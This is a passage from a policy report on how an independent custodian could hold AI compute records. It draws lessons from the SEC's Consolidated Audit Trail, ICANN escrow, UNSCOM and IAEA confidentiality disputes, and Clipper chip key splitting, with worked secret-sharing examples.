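The CAT's total cost more than quadrupled, but the volume grew more than tenfold, so the cost per record fell. Critics of the CAT's "cost overruns" rarely mention this. The owners later cut the 2025 budget to $188 million and set the 2026 budget at $156 million, partly by reducing processing. The SEC has also let them delete data older than three years, and some options quotes after six months.

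A compute custodian's costs would depend heavily on how much detail it kept. Suppose it covered ten million chips. One location check per chip per day would produce 3.65 billion records a year, a tiny fraction of the CAT's volume. One utilisation reading per chip per second would produce

10,000,000 × 31,536,000 ≈ 3.15 × 10¹⁴ records,

or 315 trillion, about twice what the CAT received in 2024.

### From names to codes

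The 2016 plan required the CAT to store customers' names, addresses, dates of birth, account numbers and Social Security numbers. Brokers and privacy campaigners objected that the data would attract thieves, and the SEC responded by exempting Social Security numbers, account numbers and full dates of birth in March 2020, then the names, addresses and years of birth of American individuals in February 2025. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) made these changes permanent, extended them to foreigners and companies, and let the CAT's owners delete the details they already had.

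Regulators can still use a code to follow one customer across several brokers. The broker runs the customer's Social Security number through a standard formula and sends the result to an isolated part of the CAT, which transforms it again into a customer ID. All brokers must use the same formula, or one customer would end up with several codes. But there are only a billion possible nine-digit numbers, so anyone who learned the formula could run them all through it and match the results to people. The second transformation prevents this only if the CAT keeps part of it secret.

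An investigator who sees a suspicious pattern under one code can still use the blue-sheet system to get the customer's name, address, taxpayer number and employer from a broker. This is slower than a search, and the broker learns that someone is interested in the customer. But a thief who copied the CAT would get trades without names, and an official who wanted to identify a customer out of curiosity would have to involve somebody outside the agency.

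The American Securities Association, which represents brokers and financial advisers, wants to abolish the codes too, because they let regulators track ordinary investors. The New York Stock Exchange says it needs the codes to police trading. Other firms told the CAT's owners that they would face many more requests for customer records without the codes.

Codes could also help a regulator notice when a customer splits its training between two cloud companies. If the hypothetical Malaysian start-up did this, an independent custodian that received both companies' monthly totals under the same code could add them without knowing the start-up's name. An investigator with legal authority would then ask one of the cloud companies for the name.

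The start-up could defeat this by renting through two subsidiaries with different registration numbers. The CAT has a similar weakness with foreign customers, who may show different identity documents to different brokers and so receive several codes. Codes also hide large customers poorly. Few companies rent 10,000 chips, so anyone who read the industry news could probably guess which code belonged to the start-up. The bank and the research groups, with a few hundred chips each, would be harder to identify.

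### The lawsuits and the proposed takeover

Investors sued the SEC in Texas in 2024, arguing that Congress had never authorised the CAT and that collecting everyone's trades without a warrant was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. The Supreme Court has generally held since the 1970s that people lose most of that protection for records they share with a company, but in 2018 it made an exception for long-term phone location data. The investors need a court to treat a complete trading history more like the location data. In February 2026 the judge kept the case on hold until 15 July at the SEC's request, so the constitutional question was still open when the SEC began its review of the CAT in April.

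Brokers had more success challenging the funding. In 2023 the SEC approved a model that, according to the brokers' trade body SIFMA, placed more than 80% of the costs on them (quoted in CFO Brew's *SEC approves new funding proposal for the Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2023). A federal appeals court struck the model down in July 2025. *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* says the court did so mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers.

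CAT LLC then paid for the CAT from its reserve. Its *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025) projected no revenue and $156.4 million in expenses, so the $119.1 million reserve would have run out around the end of September. In March 2026 the SEC approved a temporary funding model that splits each trade's fee equally among the self-regulatory organisation, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. Eight days later, the American Securities Association and others challenged it in the same appeals court. FINRA (2026) proposed broker fees for the period from 1 May. Under the model, brokers cannot be billed after March 2028.

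Under the November proposal, the SEC would own the CAT and pay for it with money appropriated by Congress. Brokers and exchanges would keep reporting much the same data, but to the SEC or a contractor it chose. Comments are due by 25 January 2027. Legis1 reports that SIFMA and three of the CAT's most important owners, FINRA, Nasdaq and Cboe, had all supported paying for it this way.

Public ownership would make one agency answerable for the budget. SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* blames the current structure for "insular decision making". But the campaign group Better Markets, which also favours SEC control, fears that Congress may not provide enough money. The proposal acknowledges that a shortfall could force the CAT to compete with the SEC's other programmes for funding, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog urges SEC to secure funding before taking control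 of trade-tracking system* (2026).

The SEC has a mixed record of protecting data. In 2016 hackers broke into Edgar, its system for company filings, and traders used the unpublished results the hackers stole. An SEC employee later opened an enforcement file from home without permission and let her adult son look at it. He posted a screenshot on X in May 2025. Prosecutors declined to charge either of them. Neither incident involved the CAT, but both are relevant to having the SEC own it.

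### What counts as capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss call regulation captured only when an industry has deliberately and repeatedly turned it away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. The test for a custodian can be more precise because a custodian has a written duty. A custodian is captured if it repeatedly departs from that duty to favour a party that controls something the custodian needs, and does so because of that control. The party may be a government or an industry. Overspending is not capture, and neither is obeying a lawful request that the custodian's rules allow.

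The CAT provides no clear evidence of capture through funding, which is the most obvious route. The brokers, who by their own account were paying most of the bill, had no vote. They could weaken the CAT only by suing, which is a legitimate way to object. The exchanges could approve budgets that other firms would largely pay. This gave them less reason to control costs, but it does not show that they neglected their duty to keep the records.

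The evidence on appointments is stronger. Each exchange gets one vote on the CAT's governing committee and can choose anyone to cast it. As FINRA has complained, four groups of affiliated exchanges held 21 of the 27 votes in 2025. A simple majority required 14 votes and a two-thirds majority required 18, so these groups could pass anything if they agreed. If each group had only one vote, they would have held four of ten.

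Those owners also asked to permanently exempt part of their own business from the database, namely orders and quotes that people call out on exchange trading floors. They argued that recording these would be expensive, using cost estimates that assumed each floor participant would hire a full-time employee to report to the CAT. In June 2025 the SEC allowed an exemption only until July 2030, because it thought cheaper methods were possible and the owners had not proved their case. The exemption may leave out little, since much of this information already reaches the CAT electronically. The request is the closest thing to capture in the CAT's public record, and the SEC could limit the exemption because, as the outside regulator, it had a veto.

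Relying on a single contractor can also give it too much influence. The exchanges first hired Thesys, which fell badly behind schedule, and replaced it with FINRA in 2019. Switching would be harder now that the database holds hundreds of trillions of records. SIFMA has suggested that FINRA CAT could keep operating the system even under SEC ownership. There is no public evidence that FINRA CAT has exploited its position. FINRA CAT runs the database on Amazon's cloud, and a compute custodian that did the same would depend on one of the companies it was supposed to monitor.

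The CAT has more than one user, but the SEC writes its rules and approves its fees. In September 2025 the SEC relaxed some of the CAT's processing and storage requirements on its own initiative, and it now proposes to end the owners' role. This is strong evidence that the CAT depends on one government body, but not that it has been captured, because its duty is to serve regulators. A compute custodian would also have a duty to protect the companies in its records. The custodian would be captured if BIS regularly got it to hand over utilisation histories that its rules protected by threatening to end its contract.

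### Escrow with almost no discretion

The internet's domain name system uses a much narrower kind of independent custodian. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates domain names, requires registrars, the companies that sell the names, to deposit their registration records with an approved escrow agent. The deposits allow another registrar to take over if one fails. When the registrar RegisterFly collapsed in 2007, ICANN struggled to obtain its records of which customers owned which domain names.

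Under ICANN's standard contract with registrars, the agent may use the deposited data only to check that it is complete, consistent and in the right format. It releases the data to ICANN if the registrar's contract is terminated or expires without renewal. The routine checks on each deposit also partly test whether a replacement registrar could use the records. The agent does not decide whether an investigation is justified, so anyone who captured it would gain little. The arrangement could still fail if the agent were careless or ICANN wrongly terminated a registrar's contract.

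This would suit detailed utilisation logs, which investigators seldom need. The Malaysian company could deposit them with an agent that would release a customer's logs only on a court order, and would transfer the whole archive to a named successor if the company went bankrupt. It would suit a chip registry less well, because BIS has to search one routinely to find duplicates and missing chips.

### Terms for a compute custodian

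A custodian for a chip registry and coded monthly totals would need income that neither a large chipmaker nor BIS could cut off in a dispute. A law could set a fee on each advanced chip for several years at a time. If the custodian cost $20 million a year and companies shipped two million chips a year, the fee would be $10 per chip, or $160,000 for the Malaysian company's 16,000. The custodian should also hold at least a year's expenses in reserve. The CAT's reserve at the start of 2026 would have covered about nine months of expenses, roughly the time between the court's ruling and the start of the new broker fees.

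The law should give each corporate group at most one vote on the board, and give most seats to people who work for neither the monitored companies nor the government. Customers such as the start-up should also have a vote. The law has to provide for outside votes explicitly, because in 2022 a federal appeals court held that the law behind plans like the CAT did not allow outsiders to vote on their governing committees, so the brokers' advisers have no vote.

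A custodian that pays nothing after a breach has less reason to prevent one. The CAT's owners proposed capping their liability to each broker at $500 a year, but the SEC rejected the proposal in 2021. A compute custodian should have to compensate the companies and people its mistakes expose, and carry insurance to cover those claims. Some cap is reasonable, since a single claim over a leaked training schedule could otherwise bankrupt the custodian, but the cap should not apply to reckless or deliberate disclosure.

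Outside auditors should test the custodian's security and its search logs every year and publish how many searches each agency made. The security standards should be binding from the start. The SEC proposed tighter security standards for the CAT in 2020 but withdrew them in June 2025, according to LexBlog's *SEC formally withdraws various proposed rules* (2025). The auditors should report to the legislature as well as the board, because a captured board could hide a bad result.

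The custodian should name its successor before it starts operating. It could deposit an encrypted copy of the registry with an escrow agent each week, and once a year the successor should try to rebuild a working system from test data in the same format. If the government took over the custodian, BIS might end up holding records that companies had sent to an independent body under different rules, much as brokers' records may soon pass to the SEC. The law should therefore require the custodian to delete its existing records before the new owner takes control, unless the legislature approves the transfer.

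## UN weapons inspectors and the nuclear agency: records held by an international body

The SEC can propose to take over the CAT because the database exists under American law. An international organisation that kept a chip registry would answer to several governments, so no single government could take its files on its own authority. Two organisations have held comparable records about weapons. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched for Iraq's banned weapons in the 1990s, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps confidential declarations on nuclear sites. Critics have accused both of letting hostile intelligence services see their confidential information, and the evidence is much stronger against UNSCOM.

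### Two proposals for an international registry

The more detailed proposal is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Each government would give a new organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, a register of every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and serial numbers, and how they were connected. Governments would file it within 120 days of the treaty taking effect and update it at least every 90 days. They would also need the body's approval before moving any chips.

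The United States and China would initially govern this organisation. It would have to give both governments everything it received or produced, unfiltered, including the registers, monitoring data and inspection results. Other members would have no right to this information, though the two governments could share it with some of them.

The hypothetical Malaysian cloud company has 16,000 accelerators, each about as fast as an H100, which puts it at roughly a thousand times the threshold. Malaysia's government would register the data centre, and officials in Washington and Beijing could read the entry, but Malaysia could not demand to see their countries' entries.

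Scher and colleagues include this access because they expect the United States and China to insist on checking each other's compliance independently. They are probably right, but the access undermines the draft's other protections. For example, inspectors may not remove data from a site where a company is training a model, but the Coalition Technical Body may ask for copies of the model. Read literally, the rule against withholding would require the body to give those copies to both governments.

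*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that chipmakers report their production and sales to an international body. A central database would also record each chip's serial number, location, declared use, and past and present owners. Governments would use the data to refuse export licences, investigate smuggling and coordinate sanctions. The description of the database does not specify which governments could read which entries, although this would largely determine whether companies could trust the database.

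*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that the United States and its allies, rather than an international agency, hold the registry, using reports from as few as six companies. A separate agency would set safety standards and monitor compliance. According to Ansari, all such proposals were still conceptual or in early negotiation in April 2026.

### UNSCOM's borrowed staff and equipment

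The Security Council created UNSCOM in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Governments lent it most of its inspectors and usually kept paying them. The United States also lent it a U-2 spy plane and pilots. UNSCOM had too few analysts, so from the mid-1990s it took some of the U-2 film to Israel for interpretation. Israel, which had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, therefore saw pictures that the UN had collected to disarm Iraq.

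From 1996 UNSCOM secretly intercepted Iraqi communications to learn how officials were hiding weapons material. It relied on American, British and Israeli intelligence agencies to decrypt and translate the recordings. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who helped run this work, resigned in August 1998. He later complained that the United States had taken over the eavesdropping that year and kept most of the results from UNSCOM.

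In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM for its own spying. In March the *Washington Post* described a separate operation that UNSCOM apparently hadn't known about. American technicians had installed a system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi sites, and had hidden antennas in it to intercept Iraqi military communications.

Unnamed US officials confirmed to the *New York Times* that American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. The State Department denied working with anyone at UNSCOM to collect information to undermine the Iraqi government, which is narrower than denying that it had spied. Richard Butler, who ran UNSCOM, denied that the commission had spied for anyone. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan's spokesman said the UN had heard only rumours.

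UNSCOM's own interceptions, and its dependence on governments to process them, are well established. The claim about the hidden antennas rests on the newspaper's sources, and it is still unclear how much the United States learned from the antennas or what it did with the information. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. The military analyst William Arkin argued that the choice of targets drew on what inspectors had learned about Saddam Hussein's security services. Iraq never let UNSCOM back in, though the spying was not the only reason, since Iraq had been obstructing inspectors for years.

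If the *Post* was right, the United States could get UNSCOM's data without breaking into its files, because American technicians had built the equipment that collected it. An international chip registry could have the same weakness if it relied on Nvidia's software or on location servers run by one member's contractors. The registry's own engineers should be able to inspect and replace the software and the servers.

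### What the successor changed

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC. Its inspectors were UN employees, and the UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government. The UN paid them out of Iraq's oil revenue, so UNMOVIC, unlike UNSCOM, did not need governments to cover its inspectors' salaries.

Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, also changed how it handled intelligence. Governments could give it tips but would get no intelligence in return, and only a few of its staff could see the most sensitive material. Under a similar rule, BIS could tell an international registry that it suspected a data centre in Johor of smuggling. BIS would then learn the outcome from a report to all members and would not receive the data centre's file. Governments have less reason to share what they know if they get nothing back. The draft treaty would do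 the opposite of Blix's rule by giving two governments unrestricted access.

These reforms gave governments fewer opportunities to place spies on the staff, but could not stop them from eavesdropping. Blix later said he suspected that someone had bugged him. In 2004 the *Washington Post* reported that the United States had intercepted calls between Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, and Iranian diplomats.

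The Security Council closed UNMOVIC in 2007 and asked the Secretary-General to keep its sensitive records under strict control. Some of those records could have helped someone make weapons, and such information stays dangerous for decades. Most chip records would lose their value much sooner, so a treaty could require their destruction when the organisation holding them closed.

### The nuclear agency's confidentiality rules

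Most countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA and give it design information about their nuclear plants. The agency also collects encrypted data from more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. Its standard inspection agreement, from the early 1970s, requires it to take "every precaution" to protect commercial secrets and other confidential information.

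The agreement forbids the agency from passing this information to any country, organisation or person, with two main exceptions. Staff may see what they need for their inspection work, and the 35-country Board of Governors may receive specific information when the agency needs to share it to do its job. The agency needs the Board's approval and the country's consent to publish even a summary of that country's nuclear material.

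Agency staff classify records by sensitivity, which determines how the records must be stored and sent. Staff may open only the records their work requires, and their duty of secrecy continues after they leave the agency. An additional agreement that many countries have adopted since 1997 requires the agency to have procedures for handling alleged breaches of confidentiality. The Board reviews the confidentiality rules periodically.

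A country may also keep its most sensitive plant designs on its own premises, as long as inspectors can return to examine them. The same arrangement would suit compute records that an inspector needs only occasionally. The Malaysian company could keep its network plans in Johor, and the international body would keep only a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the plans.

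Each year the agency publishes its overall conclusions and totals for the sites and material it monitors, but not the contents of individual declarations. It sends its reports on countries that cause concern to member governments in confidence, and the Board sometimes releases them later. These reports often leak immediately. Journalists saw the latest report on Iran on 13 November 2026, the day the agency circulated it (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026).

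When the agency's reports leak, the source could be a diplomat from any member country that received them, and the agency has about 180 members. Iran's foreign ministry instead blamed repeated leaks on American and European pressure and called them an intentional flaw in the agency's management, according to *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Either way, a chip registry should assume that anything it sends to all members will become public. Its reports could give national totals and the number of missing chips without naming sites or customers.

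### Iran's accusations

Shortly before Israel began bombing Iran in June 2025, Iranian state media said Iran had obtained documents from Israel. According to their reports on the documents, the IAEA had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists whom Israel later killed, and the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, had coordinated closely with Israeli officials. An Iranian member of parliament later claimed that inspectors had carried spy chips in their shoes.

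This evidence is weak. No independent party has authenticated the documents, and the lawmaker offered no public proof. Israel also had other sources, including a large archive of nuclear records that its agents stole from a warehouse in Tehran in 2018. Israel's knowledge of a scientist's name or a plant's layout therefore does not show that the information came from the IAEA.

Grossi's best-known public answer addressed a different charge, that a critical agency report had led to the war. He asked who could believe that, and said the report contained little that was new. The agency had already reported, in May 2025, conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential IAEA documents. A country under inspection has a reason to steal inspectors' files, because they show what the inspectors know.

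The dispute continued in November 2026, when Mohammad Eslami, head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, accused Grossi of passing information to Iran's enemies. Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) reported no supporting evidence and no immediate reply from the agency.

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a law of July 2025. It cited security concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the Israeli and American attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). The accusations were not the main stated reason for the law, though they may have made it easier to defend.

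Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites, and in the most recent quarter they visited only the Bushehr power plant, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. The agency is supposed to verify highly enriched uranium every month, but it has been unable to check Iran's stockpile for almost a year and a half. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran has also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan but has never let inspectors visit it, and the agency does not know its exact location.

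Iran has a more concrete reason to worry about confidentiality. The Associated Press reported that Iran had written to the agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. There is no public evidence that an inspector has taken the money, but the reward gives anyone who can read the agency's files on Iran a financial motive to leak them.

### What immunity protects

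Under a 1946 treaty, the UN's archives are "inviolable" wherever they are, and a similar agreement covers the IAEA. A court in a country that accepts these rules cannot order either organisation to hand over its files. This is much stronger protection than Nvidia or a cloud company has against the CLOUD Act. The same immunity would protect the Malaysian start-up's records from both Malaysian and American courts.

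A new organisation would have this immunity only if its founding treaty and its members' laws provided it. A general American law gives international organisations some immunity, but the US Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that organisations relying on it could be sued over some commercial activities. The law protects their archives separately. If the new organisation stored its registry on a commercial cloud, a prosecutor might serve an order on the cloud company. The organisation could object that the records were immune, but only if it learned of the order in time.

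Immunity also makes it harder to hold the organisation responsible for its mistakes. If one of its employees leaked the start-up's training plans, the start-up probably could not sue the organisation in an ordinary court. The treaty should create an independent panel that can award compensation, and require the organisation to waive an employee's immunity when there is good evidence that the employee sold records.

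Legal immunity gives no practical protection against intelligence services, which can bribe an employee or tap a phone without going to court. National agencies face foreign spies too, but BIS can hire American citizens, require security clearances and ask the FBI to investigate a suspected leak. An international organisation has no police force and has to recruit from the countries whose intelligence services may want its records. Some of its staff may also expect to return to government jobs at home, which gives those governments influence over them even if the organisation pays their salaries.

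### When a member withdraws

A government can leave a treaty, whereas a cloud company cannot opt out of the laws of the country where it operates. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea expelled inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal the next month and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A government can also stop most inspections without formally leaving the treaty, as Iran has done.

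If Malaysia stopped cooperating with an international chip registry, the registry would still have the serial numbers of the company's 16,000 accelerators. But after six months it would have missed two of the draft treaty's quarterly updates and would not know whether the chips were still in Johor. A national agency can also lose track of chips abroad, but at home it can fine a company or search its premises.

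Withdrawal creates a further problem if members have already copied the registry. Under the draft treaty, China or the United States could leave with a full list of the other's registered chip clusters. The organisation could reduce this risk by letting officials from both countries examine entries at its offices without taking copies. The draft already places similar restrictions on inspectors at training sites. The officials could still check whether a serial number appeared twice or a site had missed an update, but a country that withdrew would keep only what its officials remembered.

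## The Clipper chip: keys split between two government agencies

An official who can read a registry but not copy it can still misuse its contents. Encrypting the records and splitting the key gives stronger protection, because nobody can then read them alone. The US government planned to split keys this way with the Clipper chip, which it announced on 16 April 1993. The chip would encrypt telephone calls, and two federal agencies would each hold half of a key that could decrypt them.

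The government wanted people to have strong encryption without losing its own ability to tap phones. In *Key Escrowing Today*, Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid described the system as its defenders saw it. Smid managed the escrow programme, and Denning had reviewed it as an outside expert.

### The key in each chip

AT&T sold a device that contained the chip and plugged into a telephone between the handset and the base. When two people with these devices spoke, the devices agreed on a new "session key" for that call. The devices used this key to encrypt both sides of the conversation, so anyone tapping the line would have heard only noise.

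To let police decrypt calls, the designers gave each chip its own serial number and permanent secret key. At the start of a call, the chip encrypted the session key with its permanent key and attached the serial number. It encrypted the result again with a "family key" that all the chips shared, and sent this package with the call. Police equipment with the family key could read the serial number, but it needed the chip's permanent key to recover the session key and decrypt the conversation.

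The two agencies, called escrow agents, were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and the Treasury's Automated Systems Division. Their officers had to be in the room while a contractor programmed the chips. A workstation generated each chip's permanent key, divided it into two parts and wrote the parts to floppy disks. Each agency took one set of disks and stored it in safes that took two people to open.

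### Dividing the key in two

The workstation split each chip's key using an operation called exclusive-or, which compares two bits and gives 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. It picked NIST's half at random, then compared that half with the key, bit by bit, to get the Treasury's half.

| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Chip's key | 1011 |
| NIST's half (random) | 0110 |
| Treasury's half | 1101 |

Comparing the two halves in the same way gives back 1011. A thief who steals only one half, whether NIST's or the Treasury's, learns nothing about the key. For example, a thief with NIST's 0110 still doesn't know the Treasury's half. If that half were 0000, the key would be 0110, and if it were 1111, the key would be 1001. Each of the 16 possible Treasury halves gives a different key, and all 16 keys remain as likely as they were before the theft.

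Giving each agency 40 bits of Clipper's 80-bit key would have been much less secure, because a thief who stole one half would have had to try only 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) possibilities for the other. A thief with one exclusive-or half would still have to try all 2⁸⁰, about a trillion trillion.

Splitting the keys protected them only in storage, because each whole key existed in the workstation that created it and would exist again in the police decryption machine. When a member of the public complained that the chip did not truly implement two-party control, NIST acknowledged that true two-party control had not been a design criterion and said it would rely on administrative controls.

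### Any two of three holders

An exclusive-or split fails if either holder loses its half or refuses to cooperate. NIST and the Treasury each kept four copies of their disks, but each extra copy could also be stolen. The cryptographer Adi Shamir had published a more flexible method in 1979, which lets the designer choose how many holders are needed to rebuild the key.

Suppose the hypothetical Malaysian cloud company encrypts its utilisation logs, and the key is the number 7. (A real key would have dozens of digits.) The company picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line

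y = 7 + 4x.

It gives each of three holders one point on the line and keeps the slope secret.

| Holder | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian regulator | 1 | 11 |
| BIS | 2 | 15 |
| Independent auditor | 3 | 19 |

Only one straight line passes through any two points. If the regulator and the auditor cooperate, they can calculate the slope as (19 − 11) ÷ (3 − 1) = 4. The key is the line's height at x = 0, which is 11 − 4 = 7. BIS and either of the other two holders would get the same key, so the logs stay readable even if one holder loses its point or refuses to help.

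One point is not enough to find the key, since countless lines pass through it. With ordinary whole numbers it still reveals a little, because a regulator who knew that the slope was positive would know that the key was below 11. Real systems therefore use clock arithmetic, in which numbers start again from 0 when they reach a chosen prime. With the prime 13, the three y values become 11, 2 and 6, and every possible key from 0 to 12 fits the regulator's point with exactly one slope, so the regulator can't rule out any of them.

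To require three holders, the company would use a parabola instead of a line, because it takes three points to determine a parabola. Neither version checks the contents of the logs, so a company could still encrypt false ones.

### Release on a wiretap order

The Department of Justice's *Authorization Procedures for Release of Encryption Key Components in Conjunction with Intercepts* (1994) set out how federal investigators would get a key:

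1. Investigators with legal authority to tap a line would discover that a Clipper chip was encrypting the calls, and read its serial number.
2. They would send both escrow agents a certificate stating who was conducting the wiretap, the source of the legal authority and when it expired. The certificate would also give the serial numbers of the chip and the decryption machine.
3. Each agent would release its half of the key.
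4. The machine would combine the halves and decrypt the calls.
5. By the end of the wiretap, the investigators would have to give up the ability to decrypt that chip's calls.

In the first version of the system, escrow officers would have carried the disks to the police. Denning and Smid wrote that the finished system should let investigators decrypt calls within two hours of presenting a valid certificate.

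Neither agent had to see the court order. The procedures required only a docket number or similar reference. A government lawyer had to confirm the certificate, but could do so after the agents had released the key. Splitting the keys therefore protected people well against a corrupt clerk at NIST, who would have had only half of each key. It protected them much less against a police officer with a false certificate, because both agents would have received the same certificate and neither had a duty to investigate it.

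Each release also exposed every recorded call the device had encrypted or would encrypt, because its key was permanent. When a company raised this problem, NIST replied that future chips could include technical limits.

### Why the plan failed

The two escrow agents were not independent of the government that wanted the keys. The heads of Commerce and the Treasury answered to the president, and so did the Attorney General, whose department wrote the procedures for releasing keys and whose investigators would use them. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994) states that the government chose the agents because they could protect sensitive information and respond quickly, but does not mention independence.

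NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) summarised 320 comments, and nearly all of those from companies and individuals opposed the plan. A campaign group had collected most of the comments, so they were not a representative survey. Some commenters argued that the government could not act as an independent escrow agent. NIST did not really answer this objection, which it called a policy issue separate from the technical standard.

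The encryption algorithm, Skipjack, was also secret. NIST's reason was that anyone who knew the algorithm could have built a device that used it without depositing the keys. Outside experts, including Denning, examined Skipjack and found no significant risk of a hidden weakness. But buyers could not check for themselves, and the NSA, which had designed the algorithm, was one of the agencies most interested in listening to calls. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the escrow mechanism was unsound.

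People whose keys the agents wrongly released had little recourse. The escrow procedures stated that they did not create "any substantive rights for individuals intercepted through electronic surveillance", and that breaking them would not be grounds for excluding lawfully acquired evidence from a trial. Victims of illegal wiretaps could still sue under ordinary wiretap law. But if the wiretap was legal and the agents had broken only the escrow procedures, those procedures gave the victim no remedy.

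Foreign buyers had even less reason to accept the chip. The US government would have let American companies export it to most customers, but a German company that bought it would have given US agencies the means to decrypt its calls, with no say over when they did so.

Clipper was voluntary, and customers could buy encryption without escrow. Only one commercial phone product included the chip, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. NIST had estimated that the escrow system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. A million users would have brought the running cost to $16 each per year, but Clipper had far fewer.

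### The cryptographers' objections

After Clipper, the US government promoted broader schemes in which private companies could hold the keys. Eleven specialists criticised these schemes in a 1997 report, which they updated a year later. In the update, *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1998) argued that the main risks came from governments' demand for fast, secret access to everybody's communications.

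A store of keys would attract thieves and could tempt its own staff. The system would also be very complex, because more than 17,000 American law enforcement agencies might request keys, and the escrow agents would have to verify each request quickly. Since access would be secret, key owners, who have the strongest reason to notice misuse, would not know about it.

Splitting keys would reduce the danger of theft but not remove it, because attackers could target the system that put the halves back together. The group estimated that dividing a key in half would at least double the escrow agents' costs.

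In defence of escrow, Denning and Smid pointed to Clipper's safeguards against insiders: no one person could open a safe, the people who programmed chips could not act as escrow officers, and the agencies logged every request. Critics of the 1997 report said that it assumed one huge central system, that companies were already developing escrow products, and that the benefits outweighed the costs. The group that wrote the report answered that decentralised systems had the same problems, and that the commercial products mostly served businesses that wanted to recover their own stored files. It left policymakers to weigh the benefits against the costs, so the report is strong evidence that escrow is risky but does not settle whether the risk is worth taking.

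The US government gave up its push for key escrow in 2000, but FBI director James Comey and British prime minister David Cameron revived the argument in 2014 and 2015, warning that encryption was again putting criminals out of reach. Comey said he wanted a "front door" with court orders and clear rules, and argued that companies could build in access more safely if they planned for it from the start.

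Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) argued in *Keys Under Doormats* that giving governments access to encrypted data had become more dangerous since the 1990s. Many services now delete each session key after use so that a later theft exposes no old messages, and escrow would require them to keep a way of recovering those messages. They also noted that security engineers would normally split such valuable keys or store them offline, but this was impractical because police wanted fast access. They also asked whether the United States and China could ever agree on an escrow agent.

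The group's best evidence came from phone networks. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used a wiretapping feature in Vodafone Greece's equipment to listen to about 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister. Vodafone had not ordered the feature, which came with an upgrade, so it lacked the tools to audit it. The company discovered the intrusion only after some text messages were not delivered.

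### What carries over to compute records

The objection about independence applies fully to compute records. If BIS and NIST each held a share of the Malaysian company's key, the Commerce Secretary, who oversees both, could order them to release their shares. Holders need different superiors and different funders, and preferably different software, because a flaw in shared software could expose every share. The three holders in the example above meet the first two conditions. But whenever BIS and the Malaysian regulator disagreed, the auditor would have the deciding vote, so both governments would try to influence who is appointed auditor.

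Each holder should also receive the court order itself, and at least one should be required to check it. Otherwise, three holders would accept a false request as easily as Clipper's two would have.

Concentration is still a problem, but the company could limit the damage by using a separate key for each customer and month, whereas Clipper's keys were permanent. Releasing one key would then open one month of the start-up's logs and none of the bank's.

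Complexity is less of a problem for compute escrow, which would involve a limited number of large data centres and a few agencies instead of millions of phones and thousands of police forces. In 1998 Abelson and colleagues accepted that small key recovery systems are not difficult to design. In 2015 they wrote that companies' escrow of the keys to their own stored data worked tolerably well, though it would not scale to the whole internet. However, several governments would have to agree on the rules for compute escrow, which could be harder than the engineering.

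Compute escrow would rarely need the speed that wiretapping does. Police want to hear a call while it is happening, but the start-up's training run took 29 days to cross the EU threshold, and its logs would still be there a week later. The holders could therefore keep their shares offline and take several days to examine a request, precautions that the 2015 report said fast police access would rule out. If an official feared that a dangerous model was already in training, they would want an answer sooner, so the rules would need an emergency procedure, with a judge reviewing each use afterwards.

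The exposure of content is also a weaker objection here, since a utilisation log contains no conversations, though it is still sensitive because it can reveal the size and timing of a training run. Telephone users have no reason to keep old session keys, but cloud companies already keep usage records for billing, so escrow would add to the risk mainly if it made them keep detailed logs for longer.

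### Would location checks be a second Clipper?

Critics of the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on exported AI chips, often compare it to Clipper. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* called Clipper an example of "everything wrong with built-in backdoors". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, writing about the 2025 bill, feared that attackers could exploit a flaw in a location mechanism to find chips in sensitive government and military systems. The later text excludes chips inside the United States, but allied governments' chips would still be exposed.

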